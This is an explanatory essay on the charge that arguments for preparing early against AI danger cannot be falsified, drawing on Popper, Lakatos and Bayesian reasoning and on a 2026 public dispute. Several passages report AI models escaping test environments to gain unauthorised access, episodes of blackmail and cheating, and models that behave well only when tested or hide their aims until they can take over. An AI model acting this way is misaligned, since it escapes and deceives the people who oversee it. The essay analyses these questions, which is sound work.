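# The charge that arguments for preparing early against AI danger cannot be falsified

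## The argument for preparing before the evidence, and the objection to it

Researchers and campaigners in artificial intelligence (AI) safety commonly argue that work on safeguards against dangerous AI must start before there is direct evidence of the danger, because safeguards begun later would come too late. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The unfalsifiability charge against this early-preparation argument is that no possible observation would count against it. Some critics add that such an argument could justify any restriction on AI, or any transfer of power to the companies that already lead the industry.

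Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task, and alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Advocates of early preparation fear that people might be unable to correct or switch off an unaligned superintelligence. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made the argument in everyday terms in September 2026, when he urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place "before it is too late", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

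### The argument step by step

1. Someone may build dangerous AI.
2. Safeguards take time. Between the decision to build a safeguard and the day it works there is a lead time, L.
3. The first convincing sign of the danger comes some time before the harm itself. This interval is the warning time, W.
4. L is longer than W.
5. So work on safeguards must start before the first convincing sign.

The step from 4 to 5 is arithmetic. If the first convincing sign comes on date s, the harm follows at s + W. A safeguard begun on date t works from t + L, so it is in time only if t + L ≤ s + W, or t ≤ s − (L − W). With a lead time of six years and a warning time of two, work has to begin at least four years before the sign. If those numbers are swapped, a government can start when the sign appears and finish four years before the harm.

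None of this shows that work must start today. The last safe starting date is the date of the harm minus L, so if the harm were forty years away and the safeguard took six years, work could safely start as late as thirty-four years from now. Anyone who says work must start now is also forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive, and critics are entitled to ask for that forecast.

The argument fails if the danger is absent, if W is at least as long as L, or if safeguards designed early would not work on the systems that eventually arrive. The numbered steps don't state the assumption that early safeguards will work on later systems, but without it there is no benefit to starting early. Evidence against the danger itself could include a scaling plateau, meaning a lasting stall in AI capability despite more computing power, data and effort, or a run of ever more capable systems that stay easy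 to align. A history of smaller failures that developers noticed and repaired with time to spare would count against the claim that L exceeds W. Repeated failure of methods developed for one generation of AI to work on the next would weaken the case for starting early, even if the danger were real.

Opponents do seem to disagree at these points. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Both questions bear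 on whether a warning would come early enough to use. The sample is one podcast's guest list, and the paper does not judge who is right. But 76% of the conclusions in its whole collection rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which is a good reason to write the premises out.

### The charge in its authors' words

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge in June 2023 against people who expect AI to kill humanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called their position "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would know "when we are getting into a danger zone". He said these questions mostly go unanswered, apart from the retort "You can't prove it won't happen!"

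Asking what would falsify the hypothesis is different from asking where the danger zone begins. An observation that falsified the hypothesis would end the argument. A danger zone is only a threshold, so an advocate could name one without saying what would prove the whole view wrong. Some advocates have since named thresholds through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure once someone observes a stated AI capability or behaviour.

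In November 2025, three founders of the start-up Mechanize made a longer version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They were responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI trained by methods like today's will acquire preferences alien to ours and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone. The Mechanize founders wanted predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, and agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent AI will do "functionally unfalsifiable".

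Barnett and colleagues also complained that when evidence such as chatbots mostly behaving well seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two replied that their theory had been compatible with it all along. The critics called the result "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact".

The book also contains the most extreme form of the early-preparation argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that afterwards those ideas have to work "on the first try". The warning time for the failure that matters most would then be zero, so any safeguard that takes time to prepare would have to be started before the evidence arrives. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through a long middle stage, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over, in which developers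 can see problems and correct them. This means they think the warning time is long. They may be right, but anyone who claims this has accepted that the early-preparation argument rests on a factual premise that could be false.

Both pieces come from people with money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, including AI companies, and Andreessen warns of rules that would shield large AI vendors from "new startup and open source competition". Mechanize sells AI companies simulated tasks for training models to do human work, and its founders open their essay by noting that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. Their financial interest does not determine whether they are right. Andreessen applies the same principle to his opponents. He accuses some of them of profiting from alarm but says that one should still consider their arguments "on their merits".

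### Four objections under one name

The charge bundles together several complaints with different targets, and a good answer to one may leave the rest untouched.

The logical complaint is that nobody can test the claim. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it; the philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory. Premise 1 is open to this complaint because of the word "may". If it means only that dangerous AI is possible, probably no observation will ever contradict it. If it means that the danger is probable enough to be worth preparing for, then it needs a probability, which people can check against events. The usual tool is a scorable forecast, which attaches a probability to a question that has a deadline and a resolution rule, so that people can measure its accuracy.

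Explaining good news away is a fault of advocates rather than of their claim, since people can defend even a testable claim by reinterpreting every failed prediction. The likelihood ratio can expose this. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and a ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test would catch an AI system deceiving its testers with probability 0.3 if such systems are dangerous and 0.1 if they are not. Catching a deception then has a ratio of 3 and supports the claim that they are dangerous. A clean result has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so it is weaker evidence but still counts against the claim. Advocates who cite each deception as confirmation therefore have to become somewhat less confident after each clean test.

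Other critics object to what people use the argument to justify. They say it has no limiting principle, meaning a rule for identifying measures that an argument does not justify. The inequality L > W contains no such rule. It concerns when to start, and someone who accepts it may still think that the right first step is a modest research budget. At the other extreme, Andreessen cited people who reason that, since nobody can rule out catastrophe, governments should be prepared to bomb data centres.

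Another complaint is that the argument serves established AI companies, which costly rules might protect from new competitors. This could be true even if every premise of the argument were true, as Andreessen acknowledges. He cites the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition and the bootleggers who grew rich from it, and writes that profiteers use sincere reformers as cover "even when the Baptists are right". The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers part of the complaint in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), where he points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that they mean what they say, but it doesn't show who would gain from the rules.

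### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

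Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Others in the field backed the warning, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

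Coxon's case for preparing early rests partly on existing evidence, because he thinks that warning signs have begun to appear. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon counts an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the "warning shots", and believes that such events have made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

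Hubinger's admission supports both the argument for preparing early and the objection to it. If nobody has a plan, the safeguard will take a long time to develop, perhaps a very long time, which favours starting early. But years of early work have failed to produce it, which is what one would expect if early work were of little use.

People who shared the same alarm that week proposed very different measures. Türk wanted guarantees, Coxon wanted pacing agreements and perhaps a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The five steps give no reason to choose one of these measures over another, so the complaint about a missing limiting principle is a strong one here.

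A backlash followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests amplified it. The better-known critics should be considered separately, because most of them did not make the unfalsifiability charge.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the extinction story is badly argued. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants for the sake of argument a superintelligence that wants to take over, but says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how it would then kill every last person. In attacking premise 1 this way, he presupposes that it can be assessed. He does make the complaint about incumbents, saying that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He also observes that none of the safety work that doomers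 sponsored has led to "a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem". This bears on whether early safeguards would work, and it is probably his most useful point against the early-preparation argument.

The science writer Philip Ball explicitly sets testability aside. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that journalists and politicians have let the AI industry decide what the story is and who counts as an expert on it. His objection resembles the complaint about incumbents, though he worries more about control of public debate than about protection from competitors.

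Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, thinks the claims of AI danger are false. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". His leading argument, which Alexander (2026) quotes in order to answer it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030. He judged it by its dates, as one would a forecast that can fail, and remarked that 2027, its most likely year at the time of publication, was about six weeks away. Pinker comes closer to saying that the claims cannot be falsified when he discusses Alexander's odds of extinction, which, according to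 Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, he dismissed as "moods with decimal points".

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk pressed that point hardest in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), calling Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She says that nobody measured or calculated anything to get it, and that there is no base rate to use because AI has never caused an extinction. (She also gives the deadline as 2030, but that was Coxon's; Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.) Her objection shows that the estimate has little support, but not that no observation could count against it.

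The economist Tim Harford (2026) raises a harder problem in *The problem with P(doom)*. The usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, but this is unsatisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. Survival would also be weak evidence against the prediction. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and he is right, there is a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone ten years from now. If there is no danger, the chance is 100%, so the likelihood ratio of a safe decade is 0.9. Someone who started with even odds between the two views would still give Hubinger's about 47% after ten safe years. Stronger evidence has to come from events short of extinction, such as the smaller losses of money or life that Harford mentions. People can observe these and might learn something from them about the larger risk.

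In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist and science communicator Edwar Davila Montenegro accepts that researchers can study a catastrophe with no precedent by investigating mechanisms and testing components, but says that a credible forecast should also "explain which observations would change it". Neither Coxon nor Hubinger did so in the posts that started the dispute.

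## What falsifiability requires

Karl Popper likewise demanded that psychoanalysts agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he asked which responses from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself to an analyst's satisfaction, and whether analysts had ever discussed the question.

He had begun worrying about this in Vienna in 1919. Admirers of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler saw confirmations of their theories everywhere, and he came to think that this apparent strength was a weakness. Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain why one man would push a child into the water to drown it and why another would give his life trying to save the child. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation, unlike theirs, made a prediction that could have failed. It implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and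 if the photographs of 1919 had shown no shift, the theory would have been wrong.

Popper drew his criterion from this contrast. He wrote that a scientific theory is a prohibition and that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is." Testability comes in degrees, because some theories are more open to refutation than others.

Popper was trying to separate science from everything else, and he said he was not asking when a theory is true or when people should accept it. He thought that science often errs and that pseudoscience may happen to be right. He mentions that Galileo rejected the correct idea that the moon causes the tides, probably because it came from astrology. Supporters of a theory that fails the criterion cannot claim that empirical evidence backs it, but the theory may still be meaningful and important, and it may become testable later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's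 *Karl Popper* gives his example of Copernicus, whose sun-centred universe yielded no prediction that could have failed until later astronomers found ways to test it.

If the unfalsifiability charge succeeded completely, advocates of early preparation would have to stop citing observations in their support. But the danger could still be real, so Andreessen's word "non-scientific" could be accurate even if his opponents are right.

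### Claims that fit the criterion badly

The criterion works best on universal laws. For example, one black swan refutes "All swans are white." Much of the argument for preparing early consists of other kinds of statements.

The premise that someone may build dangerous AI is hard to refute because it is close to a claim that something exists, or will exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of unicorns: failing to see one here does not show that there are none elsewhere. Forty harmless AI systems likewise do not rule out a dangerous forty-first. No number of failed searches can refute such a claim, though a single example would prove it. Advocates can make the claim falsifiable by specifying where and when to look. "There is another planet" cannot be refuted, but the astronomers who calculated Neptune's position in the 1840s could have pointed a telescope there and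 found nothing. An advocate who predicts which dangerous capability will appear, and in what year, can be proved wrong in the same way.

Probability claims are hard to falsify for a different reason. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, with a chance of one in 1,048,576, so that result does not contradict the claim that the coin is fair. In practice, people agree beforehand to treat a result that improbable as a refutation, and they can toss the coin again if anyone objects. Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate by repetition, because a decade cannot be rerun.

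Observation does not refute advice. Someone who takes an umbrella because the chance of rain is 30% has not made a mistake if the afternoon stays dry. Whether the advice to take it was good depends on the probability of rain, the cost of the umbrella and how much the person minds getting wet. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if p × b > c, where p is the chance that it will be needed, b is the loss it would then prevent and c is its cost. If b is fifty times c, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 2%. People can test estimates of p, b and c, or at least argue about them with evidence. "Start work on safeguards now" is advice of this kind, so calling it unfalsifiable is true but not much of a criticism. The criticism would be serious if nobody could test any of the factual estimates behind the advice.

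Popper's account gives little help in deciding what to prepare for, which requires trusting some predictions more than others. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, but he denied that corroboration makes a theory more likely to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this view gives no reason to trust a corroborated theory's predictions over those of an untested rival that fits the same past observations.

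### When a prediction fails

Even a theory with clear predictions can survive their failure. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that a hypothesis predicts something only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone does not determine which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem "holist underdetermination".

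When a prediction fails, blaming an assumption other than the theory being tested is often good science. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's mechanics seemed to require. They kept Newton's mechanics and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Popper approved of this repair because it produced a new prediction that could have failed. After Marxists' predictions about the coming revolution failed, he condemned them for reinterpreting both their theory and the evidence only to make the two agree.

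The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that even this account made refutation look too easy. He asked what would have happened if the astronomer Johann Galle had failed to find Neptune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, physicists would not have given up Newton's theory; they could have blamed the earth's atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) added that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if asked what would make them abandon their theory.

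Lakatos proposed instead to judge a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when something goes wrong. It is progressive if it leads people to facts that nobody expected. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, predicted the return of a comet some seventy years ahead, and it came back after both men had died. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only change the theory to fit facts already known. Lakatos advised patience with young programmes, which may need decades to get going, and wrote that "it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to improve it, provided that the record stays public.

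This describes the Mechanize founders' complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares better than the word "unfalsifiable" does. Barnett and colleagues say that the pair did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to get systems as capable as today's to behave in a friendly way. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that developers trained the models repeatedly until they said friendly things, so friendly talk reveals little about what is going on inside. That auxiliary assumption is reasonable, but the important question is whether it leads to any further prediction.

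The claim that an AI's good behaviour may be deceptive can be tested in some forms but not in others. If an advocate says that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests, it should behave worse when the tests are disguised, and testers can check this. If the advocate says instead that an AI will hide its aims until it is strong enough to win, its behaviour would match that of a friendly system until then. Unless researchers can read its aims from its internal workings, this version predicts nothing new about any system they can study. It may still be true, but an advocate who retreats to it after each good result is defending what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

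### Which parts people can test, and when

The early-preparation argument has several parts, and they become testable at different times.

| Part of the argument | When people can test it | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of a familiar kind have a long lead time | Now | Developers can compare starting and finishing dates |
| Methods that work on today's AI will work on its successors | Now, one generation at a time | Each new generation of models repeats the test |
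| Dangerous AI will arrive by a stated year | Later | The year has to pass |
| A serious but survivable failure would give little warning | Later | Nobody can time the warning until systems can fail that badly |
| AI will not spend long at a stage where it can resist control but cannot take over | Later | Developers have to reach that stage first |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone | Only by building one | A result that confirms the claim leaves nobody to record it |
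| A safeguard will hold the first time an AI could kill everyone | Only when that time comes | Earlier trials involve weaker systems |

The first row is less secure than it looks, because people can measure the lead time only of safeguards they have already built. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, such as a way to align superintelligence, the years spent on it so far give only a minimum for its lead time.

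The claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone is a clear example of a falsifiable claim in Popper's sense. It would be refuted by a single case in which people were still alive long after such a superintelligence could have killed them. But the experiment might kill everyone, so nobody who takes the claim seriously should want to run it.

Most of the practical case for starting early depends on the upper rows. A government could learn that safeguards take six years and that warning signs appear two years before serious failures, without learning whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. That would justify early work against the serious failures, but not measures that make sense only if extinction is at stake.

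### Evidence that counts in degrees

Logical refutation is too coarse a standard for most rows of this table, because few observations would settle any of them outright. Many philosophers of science prefer a Bayesian approach, in which evidence makes a hypothesis more or less probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey argued that conclusive falsification is as hard to achieve as conclusive verification, and that the Bayesian approach is closer to what scientists do.

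In Bayesian terms, a hypothesis is untestable when every observation people can actually make has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning the observation is about equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. This version of the charge is more useful than the logical one because it concerns available observations, not just conceivable ones. A hypothesis that is untestable this year can therefore become testable next year, when someone devises a better experiment. This version also distinguishes having no evidence against a claim from having no evidence about it, while the word "unfalsifiable" covers both faults.

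A made-up example shows how the calculation goes. Someone gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. Testers are about to try to provoke a system of this kind into misbehaving. The chance that it misbehaves is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The overall chance of misbehaviour is therefore

0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32.

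If the system misbehaves, the probability of danger rises to 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. If it behaves well, the probability falls to (0.30 × 0.4)/0.68, or about 0.18. The likelihood ratios are 3 for misbehavior and 0.5 for good behavior.

Weighted by their chances, the two possible conclusions average out at the starting point:

0.32 × 0.5625 + 0.68 × 0.1765 = 0.30.

Whatever the test and the starting probability, nobody can reasonably expect, before seeing the evidence, that it will on balance strengthen their belief. So if bad results raise an advocate's confidence, good results have to lower it. Suppose an advocate who starts at 0.30 would move to 0.56 after misbehaviour but stay at 0.30 after good behaviour. The average is then about 0.38, so the advocate expects to become more worried whatever the system is like. If that expectation were justified, the right probability would have been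 0.38 before the test began.

Critics sometimes overlook that a good result need not count for as much as a bad one. Yudkowsky and Soares list episodes of blackmail, cheating and similar behaviour as what their theory predicts, while treating friendly conversation as weak evidence. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list looks human rather than alien, which disputes how much more likely the bad results are if the theory is true than if it is false. But it can be consistent to treat bad results as strong evidence and good results as weak evidence. Suppose misbehaviour is rare either way, with a chance of 0.02 per test if the danger is real and 0.002 if it is not. One incident then raises the probability of danger from 0.30 to about 0.81, while one clean test lowers it only to 0.296.

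The small reductions add up, though. After a hundred independent clean tests, the probability would be about 0.06. An advocate can correctly answer that a hundred conversations with a model trained to be friendly are far from independent, so the number of friendly conversations is weak evidence by itself. But no advocate can hold that clean results are no evidence at all. If good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, then so is misbehaviour, and the incidents stop being evidence too.

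Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that a friendly AI is only pretending to the suspicion that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. The cookies look the same either way, so the probability of poisoning depends on what people knew beforehand. They know a great deal about coworkers, including that very few are poisoners. There is no comparable record for superintelligent AI, so the comparison shows that friendly behaviour cannot support the suspicion, but not that the suspicion is as far-fetched as the poisoning.

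Someone who dislikes a result can cheat by revising the 0.6 and the 0.2 after seeing it. Popper's demand for criteria "laid down beforehand" is therefore as important to a Bayesian as it was to him. Both sides would have to write down, before a test, how probable they think each result is under each hypothesis.

### A danger that science might not be able to see

The rows at the bottom of the table raise the possibility that neither experiment nor theory can settle the matter. Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, then at Carnegie Mellon University, examined this possibility in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). They begin by observing that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. Less direct experiments usually also require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one. So they ask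 whether a theoretical model could test the hypothesis instead.

"Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. It extends Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?" studies a weak version of the hypothesis, which concerns only what would happen if optimisation were unlimited and doesn't predict that anyone will reach that point. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

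A representative argument that AI is dangerous starts from the premise that people cannot specify exactly what they value, because notions such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in precise physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to disrupt the surroundings humans need to live, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. The last premise is that restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful system, which could manipulate people, build helpers, disable the restrictions or do something its designers never foresaw.

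Rather than judge this argument, Kovarik and colleagues ask what any model would need in order to be informative about it. They compare the task to checking the claim that a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A drawing with a stationary moon cannot help, whatever its other merits. By the same reasoning, they arrive at five conditions for a model of extinction by AI:

- Its designers must have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of reality.
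- Human concerns cannot be basic units of the model. A game in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of saying what harm is.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. The objects in a virtual conference venue are inert, so it fails.
- Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity. Crashing the boat in a racing game is not enough.
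- The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions. The model might contain other agents who react flexibly, or let the AI copy itself, or place the restrictions inside the world where the AI can reach them, or include effects that its designer did not know about.

A rigorous answer also requires the model to be solvable, which here means that an outstanding team of experts could find the near-optimal strategy for each goal under study and prove that it is near-optimal. Some simple variants of poker are solvable in this sense. The real world satisfies all five conditions but is far too complicated to solve.

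The other conditions make a model harder to solve because each removes a simplification that keeps the mathematics manageable. If "harm" is not a basic unit, the model has to contain whatever people and their welfare are made of. If the AI can take almost anything apart, the number of situations it might create becomes enormous, and flexible opponents increase it further. A model that fails only on solvability could still be used for experiments, but those would not amount to a proof. None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the conditions is solvable.

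They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "a phenomenon invisible to existing scientific methods". The "might" is needed because they show that the conditions are demanding but do not prove that no solvable model meets them all, and later experts may find a model that today's experts cannot. They also mention two reasons for hope. The extreme optimisation in their hypothesis may never be achievable, and researchers may be able to split the question into smaller problems with manageable models.

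This paper gives some support to advocates of early preparation. It offers a legitimate reason why nobody has produced the decisive test that Andreessen asked for, which is that there may be no such test even if the danger is real. In that case, waiting for scientific proof would mean waiting for ever, or until it was too late.

If current methods cannot detect the danger, they cannot justify a confident forecast of it or a confident denial. This is a much bigger problem for advocates who are nearly certain of disaster than for those who are less sure. Yudkowsky and Soares assert something much stronger than the claim about unlimited optimisation, and Kovarik and colleagues describe a situation in which even that weaker claim may be too hard to evaluate rigorously.

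Critics can also make an argument that the paper does not. A safeguard against extinction has to work on systems that researchers can neither model adequately nor safely build. If researchers cannot establish whether the danger is real, they will have similar trouble establishing whether a safeguard would stop it, and the argument for preparing early depends on early safeguards working. The difficulty of testing for the danger is therefore a reason not to wait, but also a reason to doubt that work done now will help. The most defensible early work would be on the smaller problems that Kovarik and colleagues hope to separate out, because researchers can at least find out whether a safeguard has failed on those.

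## The burden of proof and the testability of the opposite view

Many people who call the danger untestable believe that AI will stay safe or at least controllable. Advocates of early preparation reply that this belief is just as hard to test. If both views predict the same observations until a catastrophe happens, nothing observed before then can support one view over the other.

### The symmetry argument

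Testing one view against another means updating the odds between them:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

If an observation is three times as likely under the view that AI is dangerous as under the view that it is safe, the ratio is 3 in favour of danger, or 1/3 in favour of safety. When two views agree about everything people can observe, the ratio is 1 in both directions. Neither view can then be tested against the other, and it is unfair to hold this against only one of them.

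One participant in an online forum compared the debate to one about a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say the fire will grow and kill the dog can test their view against anyone who expects the fire to die down. But if their opponent agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will survive, no test is possible until the end. By this account, people worried about AI made testable predictions for years, while most people doubted that human-level AI was coming. Their opponents then accepted that it was coming, denied only that it would kill everyone, and complained that the worried side predicted nothing new.

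Another participant objected that falsifiability is not symmetric, and gave the Second Coming as an example. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the theory that he never will, but a day without his return would not refute the theory that he will return some day. The first participant answered that anyone who expects the return must assign some small probability to it happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against their theory.

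The two sides were using different standards. In Popper's sense, "AI will never cause a catastrophe" is the more falsifiable claim, because a single catastrophe would refute it. Critics can fairly claim that advantage, but it has little practical use because the refuting evidence would be the disaster itself. By the Bayesian standard, evidence can't favor either view if both make the same predictions. But someone who expects AI to resist control should usually expect more trouble in tests than someone who doesn't, so test results can usually favor one view over the other.

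The symmetry argument is also no defense for people who are nearly certain of disaster. One forum critic, like the Mechanize founders, wanted predictions about weaker systems. The critic seems right to argue that a theory of intelligence good enough to justify 99% confidence in doom should yield some precise ones.

Even a prediction that came true may have been impossible to falsify. Another forum participant found, in an essay that Yudkowsky's institute published in 2007, the prediction that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. But the prediction was only that an AI *can* do this, so it would not have been refuted if every AI so far had failed.

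### Where the odds start

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the conclusion depends entirely on the starting odds, which critics say favour them. Williams is broadly sympathetic to this view. Many people in AI safety expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly surpass the most capable humans and transform the world soon afterwards. That would be the largest and fastest change in human history, so Williams applies the rule that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence."

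Pinker gives another reason for low starting odds. In remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic partly supports him. Five steps that each have a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before, have only a 17% chance of all being true. But 17% is still a high chance of extinction, close to the low end of the range that Pinker attributes to Alexander, one in five to one in three. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and any others would add to the total.

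People's starting odds for an AI catastrophe depend on the comparison they choose. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed, which suggests very low odds. Humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, which suggests higher odds, although chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and could not wipe them out. There is no rule for choosing the correct comparison, so critics have to argue for a low starting point just as advocates have to argue for a high one.

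A low initial probability of danger would not settle what to do, because a small precaution against a large loss can still be worth taking. Williams similarly thinks that none of the reasons for scepticism is conclusive, and that the possibility that the worried side is right should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". He adds that the strongest sceptical arguments concern how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction of its development.

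### Pinker's forecasts and Pinker's objections

The symmetry argument can be applied to the autumn 2026 exchange between Pinker and Alexander. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and suggested that bets should be over verifiable predictions. On 6 October, Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's own predictions.

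By Alexander's account, Pinker already doubted in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. By 2022, Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined the debate, wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

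These forecasts failed. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On at least one measure, improvement has been strictly exponential. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019, according to Williams, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At the faster rate, the length grows to eight to sixteen times its previous value each year.

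An opponent chose these three statements, and none of them included a probability or a deadline. But forecasters who did give probabilities also expected too little, which suggests that the pattern is not just a result of which quotations Alexander picked.

Progress in AI can raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction without testing whether capable AI would kill anyone. Suppose, for simplicity, that only very capable AI could cause extinction. The probability of extinction is then the probability that such AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it kills everyone if it does. Someone who began with 20% for the first and 10% for the second would put the total at 2%. If AI's progress raised the first figure to 80%, the total would rise to 8%. Further progress could not raise the total above 10% unless the second figure also rose.

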